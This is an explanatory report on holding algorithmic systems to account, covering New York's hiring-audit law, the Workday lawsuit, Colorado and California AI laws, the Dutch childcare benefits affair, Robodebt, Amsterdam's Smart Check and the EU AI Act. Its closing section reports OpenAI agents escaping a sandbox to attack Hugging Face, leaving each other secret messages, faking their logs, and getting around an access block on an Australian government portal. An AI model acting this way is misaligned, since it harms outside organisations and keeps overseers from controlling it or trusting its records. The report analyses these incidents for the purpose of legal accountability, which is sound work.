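An auditor could avoid this by calculating the ratio for each position, but the rules do not require it. The rules also let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes, so two auditors could examine the same tool quite differently and both comply.

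### Why silence proves nothing

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were following the law. They had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and candidate notices from 13.

This may not be mass disobedience, because under the city's rules the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 35 per cent and experience 25 per cent. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer applies, although the score still decides many close cases.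 Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies and do not have to report their decision.

An employer that posts nothing may have no such software, may use it in a way the law does not cover, or may be breaking the law. Compliance with the audit rule could therefore have been anywhere from 4.6 per cent, if all 373 employers without an audit report used a covered tool, to 100 per cent, if none did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing posted cannot conclude that an employer has broken the law.

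The same discretion makes the published audits harder to interpret. Nearly all the audits the students found had impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found a reason to think that the law did not apply to them. Those employers would have had a motive, since a low published ratio would help anyone who wanted to sue.

The city could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software. An employer that uses it but claims the law does not apply to it would also have to state how much weight it gives the software's output. Inspectors could then check the declaration against the employer's records.

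### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

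The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The department has not fully investigated these potential violations. All 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so neither review covered employers that had not posted one.

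The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to research why it received so few complaints.

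The second refusal is odd, because the likely reason is easy to guess. Complaints work for harms that people notice, such as being overcharged at a restaurant. An applicant who never received a notice may not know that software assessed her, let alone that the city has a law about it.

### Suing the software company

Ordinary discrimination law applies whether or not an employer thinks Local Law 144 covers its software. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man in his forties with a disability, sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers. He alleges that its applicant recommendation system had a disparate impact by race, age and disability, meaning that it disproportionately disadvantaged those groups, whether or not anyone intended it. He argues that employers made Workday their agent by delegating screening to it, a theory that the court allowed to proceed in 2024. Law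 and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) notes that he does not claim Workday was his prospective employer. If the agency theory succeeds, a single case could affect a tool that many employers use.

On 16 May 2025 the court conditionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. This was not a finding of discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) explains that the standard was low, and that Mobley met it by alleging a unified policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. According to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, millions of people may have been eligible, and they had until 7 March 2026 to join.

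Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants against disparate impact, as HR Dive reports. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but the judge in Mobley's case, Rita Lin, refused to dismiss the claims. Workday also argued that California's discrimination law did not cover out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs. In June 2026 Lin let the California claims proceed because the alleged conduct took place at Workday's California headquarters, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

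The lawsuit against Workday covers age and disability, which New York's audits omit. It can also force Workday to produce data that no applicant could obtain alone. Validity matters too, because a defendant can answer a claim of racial disparate impact by proving that its test is related to the job. Damages for a large group of applicants would be a much bigger threat than $1,500 a day. But the case is almost four years old and the court has not reached these questions, and Workday could still win on a point of law unrelated to how its software works.

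### Colorado's retreat

Legislatures can also impose a duty to prevent discrimination before anyone sues. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act have prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and they require employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

Colorado passed a broader act in 2024, which would have required companies that built or used "high-risk" AI systems, including those for hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk programmes and assess the systems' impact. The act never took effect. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes its repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government. xAI challenged the act in court, and a federal magistrate judge froze enforcement. LawFuel reports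 that legislators then approved a narrower replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, said of the 2024 law that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026.

Colorado's replacement law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Morrison Foerster (2026) describes what remains as mainly notices, disclosures after an unfavourable decision and limited rights for the person affected. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act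 Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that xAI's challenge could delay it. In LaCroix's terms, Colorado has moved from the objectives axis to the information axis. The new law requires a company to tell an applicant more about a biased decision but gives it no general duty to prevent one. The European Union, meanwhile, has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, which include hiring software.

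### A market in regulators

New York's department lacked the resources for the work, and many other agencies would too. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) that governments delegate much of this work to private regulators. They developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

Under their proposal, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits. Each AI company must buy regulatory services from one of them and follow its requirements. The private regulators compete for clients. The government checks whether they achieve the outcomes and can withdraw the licence of any that does not.

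A city might limit how much more often hiring software rejects qualified applicants from one group than from another. One regulator might test the software with pairs of matched applications, and another might monitor its actual decisions. An employer could choose the cheaper or less intrusive service, but either regulator would have to keep the gap below the city's limit. In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, competition is supposed to produce better and cheaper ways of reaching public goals, but regulators would not compete on how far they achieve those goals, since the government sets them.

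The obvious danger is capture, because companies will prefer the regulator that demands the least. The deterrence condition applies to regulators too. Suppose leniency would bring a regulator an extra $2 million in fees, and losing its licence would cost it $10 million. A regulator that cares only about money will stay strict only if it sees more than a one-in-five chance of losing its licence for being lenient. The government therefore still needs experts who can check results, although they would supervise a few regulators instead of thousands of employers.

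The government also has to define a measurable outcome. A gap in rejection rates can be measured once people agree on who is qualified, but LaCroix doubts that anyone can define measurable outcomes for complicated social goals. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

### What California enacted

California's SB 813 was originally close to this idea. In the April 2025 version that Pillsbury describes, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI products, and certified developers would have had a defence against some claims for damages. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* notes that each body would have audited its own independence from industry. A later version would have created a state commission to write standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection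 Committee. The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains none of these provisions.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and submit their proposed methods. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing organizations that have conflicts of interest or misrepresent their work.

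The other law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. But SB 813 does not require any company to hire a verifier or undergo such an audit.

| | New York's Local Law 144 | Hadfield and Clark's proposal | California's two laws |
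|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company have its system checked? | Yes, if it uses a covered tool | Yes | No |
| Who pays the checker? | Usually the employer or the vendor | The regulated company | The company under assessment |
| What result must the system achieve? | None | Outcomes set by the government | None |
| What does the company gain? | Permission to use the tool, whatever the ratios | Permission to operate | Evidence that may help in a lawsuit |
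| Who supervises the checker? | The city sets independence rules but does not license auditors | The government, through licences | The state agency, through designation and registration |

In all three designs, the checker earns its income from those it checks or from their suppliers. SB 813 lets a verifier charge reasonable market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a verifier may still want to please a client in the hope of being hired again the next year.

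AB 1405 adds safeguards against capture. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, and nobody may negotiate for a job with the client while taking part in its audit. An auditor also may not assign someone to an audit who had material responsibility for the same subject at the client within the previous 12 months. Earlier versions would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit, but legislators dropped that restriction. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

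A verified company gains much less than the 2025 bill offered. If someone sues it over harm from its system, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a full defence would have allowed companies to buy protection from a verifier of their own choosing. But it also gives companies less reason to volunteer, especially those that expect a bad result.

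### Whether California mends New York's faults

California's audits should be better than New York's, at least for companies that choose to be audited. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards where suitable ones exist, to state in each report what they did not assess and where their evidence or access was insufficient, and to keep supporting records for ten years. These rules address the vague methods New York allows and some of the faults the Comptroller found in audits published there.

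They do nothing about companies that disclose no audit. An employer that posts no audit may be breaking the law in New York but not in California, where hiring a verifier is voluntary. Neither law requires a company to publish the audit report it receives, so a company that dislikes the result can withhold it and try another auditor. The auditor's records might come out in a lawsuit, but DLA Piper already advises employers in New York to have lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings from the opposing side.

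California also relies on complaints to detect bad auditors. The agency may investigate when someone reports misconduct, but a rejected applicant will not normally see the audit report and has no way of knowing that the auditor was careless. The auditor's staff are better placed to know, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation if they speak up. Designated verifiers must report to the state every year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on how well their clients' systems perform. Without that information, the state cannot judge private regulators by their results, which is what Hadfield and Clark's proposal most depends on.

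The two approaches would work better together. New York could keep its compulsory audits, require auditors to meet standards like California's, and make employers declare whether they use hiring software. It could also pay a second auditor to repeat a random sample of the audits each year. Judging by what the Comptroller's second look found, even a small sample would probably reveal many problems.

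## Welfare fraud detection: the state as operator

New York's hiring law is weak partly because the city does little to enforce it against private employers. Enforcement is harder still when the government operates the system itself. A government that uses software to find fraud or overpayment in its benefits system also writes the rules that govern the software and keeps the money it recovers. Claimants cannot get these benefits from another provider.

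### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to help decide which claims for childcare benefit to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Inaccuracy was a poor proxy for fraud, since parents can make honest mistakes on a complicated form. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty concluded that this gave non-Dutch applicants higher scores, according to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021).

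The score only helped choose whom to investigate, and much of the damage came from how officials treated parents afterwards. The authority read the law to mean that even a small mistake could require a parent to repay a whole year's benefit. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) adds that most of the families had low incomes. Removing citizenship from the model might have changed which families it selected, but those families would have faced the same repayment demands.

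The Dutch constitution already prohibited discrimination, and data protection law restricted how the authority could use people's nationality. But parents did not know how the authority had selected them, so they could hardly complain of discrimination. When parents challenged the repayment demands, the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of families, but he could only make recommendations.

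Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL, together with a few members of parliament, exposed the affair. In 2020 the data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed the courts and parliament itself as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021, about eight years after the model came into use.

More than 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government finished assessing their claims at the end of 2025. According to Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's online gazette, each recognised victim received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400. The state has also cancelled almost all the public debts that victims ran up during the affair and paid off their private arrears, according to the gazette. But almost 14,000 parents have objected to a rejection, according to a March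 document from the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The government aims to settle the objections by the end of 2026, and some parents are still claiming for further losses.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and relied on simple arithmetic. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual pay from tax records, averaged it over fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported. Anyone who could not prove otherwise received a demand for repayment.

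Averaging a person's income gives accurate fortnightly earnings only if they earn the same amount every fortnight, which people who move on and off benefits rarely do. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she has no earnings. The system divides her A$26,000 by 26 and records earnings of A$1,000 for each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty brings the calculated debt to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

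Before Robodebt, officials used averages only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. They reviewed only about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies, and asked employers for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as few staff as possible. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, later described how the scheme worked in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The department left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. It asked for evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

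In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that most debts would be based on averages. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people the online system had dealt with had debts based on averages. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reports that about 450,000 people were affected. Some died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

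### Why it took Australia five years to stop

The Social Security Act 1991 required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging income might not comply with the Act. Ministers learned in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet a month later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

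The ombudsman investigated in 2017, after many newspaper reports of false debts. According to the same corruption report, Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled him. He concluded that the system followed the law, and ministers cited his report against critics for the next two years.

Tribunal members who heard individual appeals found that an average could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department corrected those debts without appealing or changing its practice. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that averaging was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft.

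When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained a court declaration against averaging that November, after the government's Solicitor-General had advised that the method could not establish a debt without other evidence. An operator that can settle each case it expects to lose can keep treating everyone else the same way. A class action is harder to end this way, and recipients started one on the day the government announced that it would stop relying solely on averages.

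The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts that others had not yet paid. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the first class action settlement, in 2021. Lawyers challenged that settlement after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million. If all of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants qualify, they will receive an average of A$3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, claimants who choose a fixed payment should have it by March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, about 13 years after the first pilots.

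### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, when the childcare benefits affair was becoming public, and wanted to show that a city could do better. The city's caseworkers look for irregularities in each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening, send fewer people for investigation and find more of the applications with real errors. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

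The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and past benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model that let officials see how each characteristic affected the score. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that any application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn officials' habits along with the facts, as in predictive policing. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

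The city also had to define fairness, and Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model show why this was difficult.

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of the group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those with nothing to investigate, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
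| Of those it flagged, what share had nothing to investigate? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests a bias against the Dutch. Engineers generally cannot equalise all of these measures at once. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applications, with 40 worth investigating in the first and 20 in the second. In both groups, a model flags three-quarters of the applications worth investigating and a quarter of the rest. It flags 30 correctly and 15 wrongly in the first group, and 15 correctly and 20 wrongly in the second. The error rates are identical, but 33 per cent of flags are wrong in the first group and 57 per cent in the second.

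Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a defensible value judgment, but testing could not have settled it.

### How the bias changed direction

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men more often than women. The city also tested caseworkers, who were more likely to be wrong about Dutch nationals and women.

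Engineers then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants whose applications had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link between nationality and error in the data. On the test applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the engineers did not try to correct other biases, and the model became less fair to full-time parents.

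The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse says it ran from June to August, while the city's entry in the national register of government algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists April to July. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. It also led to more investigations than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

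The extra investigations are fairly easy to explain. A model trained on data in which half the cases are suspicious tends to flag too many people when suspicious cases are rare, and the city could have raised the threshold for flagging. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for part of it. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 96 of 800 men and, at a rate 22 per cent higher, about 117 of 800 women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in eight. If the real numbers were similar, the pilot was too small to establish whether the model discriminated by sex.

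Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, admitted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. His team wanted about another year to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because he did not think he could justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

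### What the recipients objected to

The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had opposed Smart Check long before the pilot. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its comments persuaded them to use fewer variables and leave out age. In March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end because it affected people's fundamental rights. The council also thought the model was disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead anyway, and did not tell elected city councillors about the pilot until the month it was due to begin.

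The 3 per cent figure is a good argument against treating every applicant as a suspect. It is a weaker argument against Smart Check, because caseworkers would still screen everyone without it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping the pilot also meant returning to a process with its own biases. The city promised a report on those biases but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

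But the recipients had also asked whether the city should be looking for fraud this way at all, which bias tests could not answer. They were more worried about the cost of living and the amount of paperwork. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. He also warned that correcting the model for nationality would not necessarily protect groups such as migrant women.

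Bias testing was the most useful technical measure, since it exposed faults in both the model and the caseworkers' decisions. Reweighting worked on past applications, but that did not guarantee it would work on new ones. Consulting welfare recipients improved the list of inputs, but they had no power to stop the project. Public records law helped journalists check the city's claims by letting them obtain the model. However, data protection rules kept applicants' individual records from them, so they had to rely on the city to run their tests. A politician accountable to the city council stopped the pilot without an order from any regulator.

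### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim those benefits. Software that only selects claims for investigation probably belongs in this category, but an authority might dispute that. Computer Weekly quotes Amnesty's complaint that it could not tell how the Act would classify Sweden's welfare AI system, partly because the Swedish authorities would not explain how the system worked.

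Before using a high-risk system, a public body must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The assessment describes how the body will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm they could suffer, and what the body will do if that happens. The body must notify a national regulator of the results. It must also assign trained people to oversee the system. They need to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too readily, and be able to overrule it. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the system's output can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

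A right to an explanation could have helped Dutch parents a great deal, because a mother who learned that her citizenship had raised her score could have complained of discrimination years earlier. But the Act would probably not have applied to Robodebt, because its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing a salary by 26 is such a rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider a legal framework for all automated government decisions, whether or not they involve AI. The framework would include plain-language notices, a clear route to review, and published algorithms that independent experts could examine.

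Smart Check is a tougher test of the Act because Amsterdam voluntarily did most of what the Act requires. The city's register entry lists a human rights impact assessment and a data protection assessment. It also describes how one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would decide. The city still launched a pilot that produced more investigations and a new bias. Human oversight can prevent a wrongful refusal of benefits but comes too late to prevent a needless investigation.

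The high-risk duties were due to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026, but the regulation that banned sexualised deepfakes also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards meant to show operators how to comply were not ready, and that some countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the duties. A duty that nobody can interpret or check may cost a lot and protect few people. Opponents objected that people would go another 16 months without these protections, and that moving a deadline once encourages operators to expect another delay.

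The case for delay is reasonable for requirements such as accuracy and robustness, which depend on technical measurements. It is much weaker for the rights assessment, since Amsterdam completed one by the end of 2023 without any European standard. National governments, which had to approve the postponement in the Council of the EU, also had an interest in it because it gave their own agencies more time. Even before the postponement, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

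### When the government must enforce the law against itself

Fines do little to deter public bodies because they move public money from one part of the state to another. In December 2021, for example, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data. The AI Act lets each member state decide whether and to what extent regulators may fine public authorities.

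Governments can still gain from an unlawful system, much as a company gains from a harmful design. The Australian government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the eventual redress at about A$2.4 billion, counting cancelled debts. But the savings appeared in the budget immediately, while taxpayers paid for the redress years later, mostly under other ministers. The royal commission began only after an election changed the government.

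Personal liability might deter officials better, but it is hard to impose. The anti-corruption commission published its findings against Withnell and Wilson in March 2026, more than ten years after the cabinet proposal. It did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the plan's development as minister and later became prime minister.

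Stopping departments from controlling the evidence would probably help more. The royal commission recommended attaching legal advice to cabinet proposals, publishing important tribunal decisions, and requiring officials to assist the ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission reports that the government has since carried out the reforms to budget proposals and to departments' dealings with the ombudsman. The royal commission also asked the government to consider setting up a body with power to audit automated decisions. But in March 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) still called for stronger regulation of such decisions.

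Even a careful and open operator needs someone else to check what it publishes. Amsterdam's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that the model is better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating. The pilot's results had contradicted that claim two years earlier. An outside auditor with access to those results could have corrected the entry quickly.

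## AI agents that exceed their authority: incident reporting and frontier AI laws

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little human involvement, broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI had not ordered the break-ins and wanted to prevent more of them. It gained nothing comparable to the savings Robodebt promised the Australian government or the money TikTok earns from its feed. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the break-ins were failures of direct alignment, which an operator has its own reasons to solve, so it is less obvious what law could add.

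### Two break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a benchmark of hacking skill. It had loosened the safeguards that make its models refuse such work because the tests ran in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the outside. Agents reached the internet anyway, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A report by METR, a non-profit that investigated the attack, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

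OpenAI said the models had been trying to obtain secret information to cheat on the test. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who dislikes the word "rogue" because it hides a more ordinary fault, a badly chosen reward in a system that people had directed and equipped for the task. Her account fits LaCroix's objectives axis, because the test score was a proxy for skill and the models could raise it by breaking into another company.

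Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. It detected and contained the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models the following week and announced this on 21 July.

In the Medicare case, the victim did not know about the breach for almost three months. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent was denied some information on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which also runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. It got around the block and opened non-public files. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026.

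| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files, and apparently nobody notices |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber agency) and take the portal offline |
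| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers hear of it |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the incident on 24 September. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

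The delay in disclosing the breach caused more anger than the damage did. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, and he agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

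### Why a well-meaning developer may take too little care

In economic terms, a developer may want to prevent break-ins and still spend too little on preventing them. Part of the harm falls on outsiders, an externality that Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, expects even from agents that serve their users loyally. Time spent on safeguards may also let a rival release first. The developer is also often the first or only one to know about its failures.

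An example with invented figures illustrates how these pressures combine. Better isolation of a test environment would cut the chance of a break-in from 10 to 2 per cent. A break-in that becomes public costs the company $50 million in lost business and outsiders $150 million. The isolation costs $3 million and takes two weeks to build. If a rival is close behind, the delay costs the company another $5 million in sales.

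| Situation | Expected saving to the company | Cost to the company | Does it build the isolation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival; every break-in becomes public | $4m | $3m | Yes |
| Close rival; every break-in becomes public | $4m | $8m | No |
| No close rival; half of break-ins stay secret | $2m | $3m | No |
| Close rival; company also pays for outsiders' losses; every break-in becomes public | $16m | $8m | Yes |
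| The same, but 60 per cent of break-ins stay secret | $6.4m | $8m | No |

The saving is the 8-point drop in risk multiplied by what the company would have to pay. For society, the isolation is worth building in every row because it prevents $16 million of expected losses. The $5 million in lost sales mostly goes to the rival, so society does not lose it. The company in the second row would like to avoid a break-in, but not enough to lose two weeks. The last two rows show why liability and incident reporting depend on each other.

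Some evidence supports the argument's claim about competition. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and, according to Semafor, dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. If the argument is right, developers should also welcome rules that also bind their rivals, and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. His statement is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had just apologised to a parliament and had other reasons to sound cooperative.

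Concern for their reputation gives AI companies some incentive to address misconduct by their systems, even without a law. OpenAI now says it spends more than $500,000 a day searching old runs for misconduct, and that a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power goes to alignment. But most of this spending came after the Hugging Face attack made headlines.

### What the law expects of an agent

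Lawyers dealt with agents who exceed their principals' instructions long before software existed. Like LaCroix, the common law of agency starts from the problem that nobody can write complete instructions, and it has three main tools for addressing it.

An agent has authority to do what the principal has said. The agent also has implied authority to do whatever they reasonably understand the task to need. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone told to send a document by 10 a.m. for no more than $100. A courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. If the post has been unreliable lately, the agent may reasonably pay the $95. If the agent spends $150, they have exceeded their authority and must pay the extra $50 themselves.

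Someone asked to research public spending on medicine has implied authority to read published statistics. If a website blocks access, a reasonable researcher understands that the task does not authorize getting around the block. When the agent's authority is unclear, the law may require the agent to ask the principal. Kolt sees a technical counterpart in research on AI systems that treat their principal's goals as uncertain and so ask for clarification more often.

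Loyalty requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit even where the instructions are silent. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the $450 one because its developer has a deal with the seller. The user asked for a price below $500, so she may never learn that anything went wrong. Neither break-in was a breach of loyalty in this sense, because OpenAI was both the developer and the user.

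The rules on delegation are more relevant to the Hugging Face attack. A human agent can appoint subagents only if he reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when he can't reach the principal. Hundreds of software agents that coordinate through a channel nobody approved have gone well beyond that authority.

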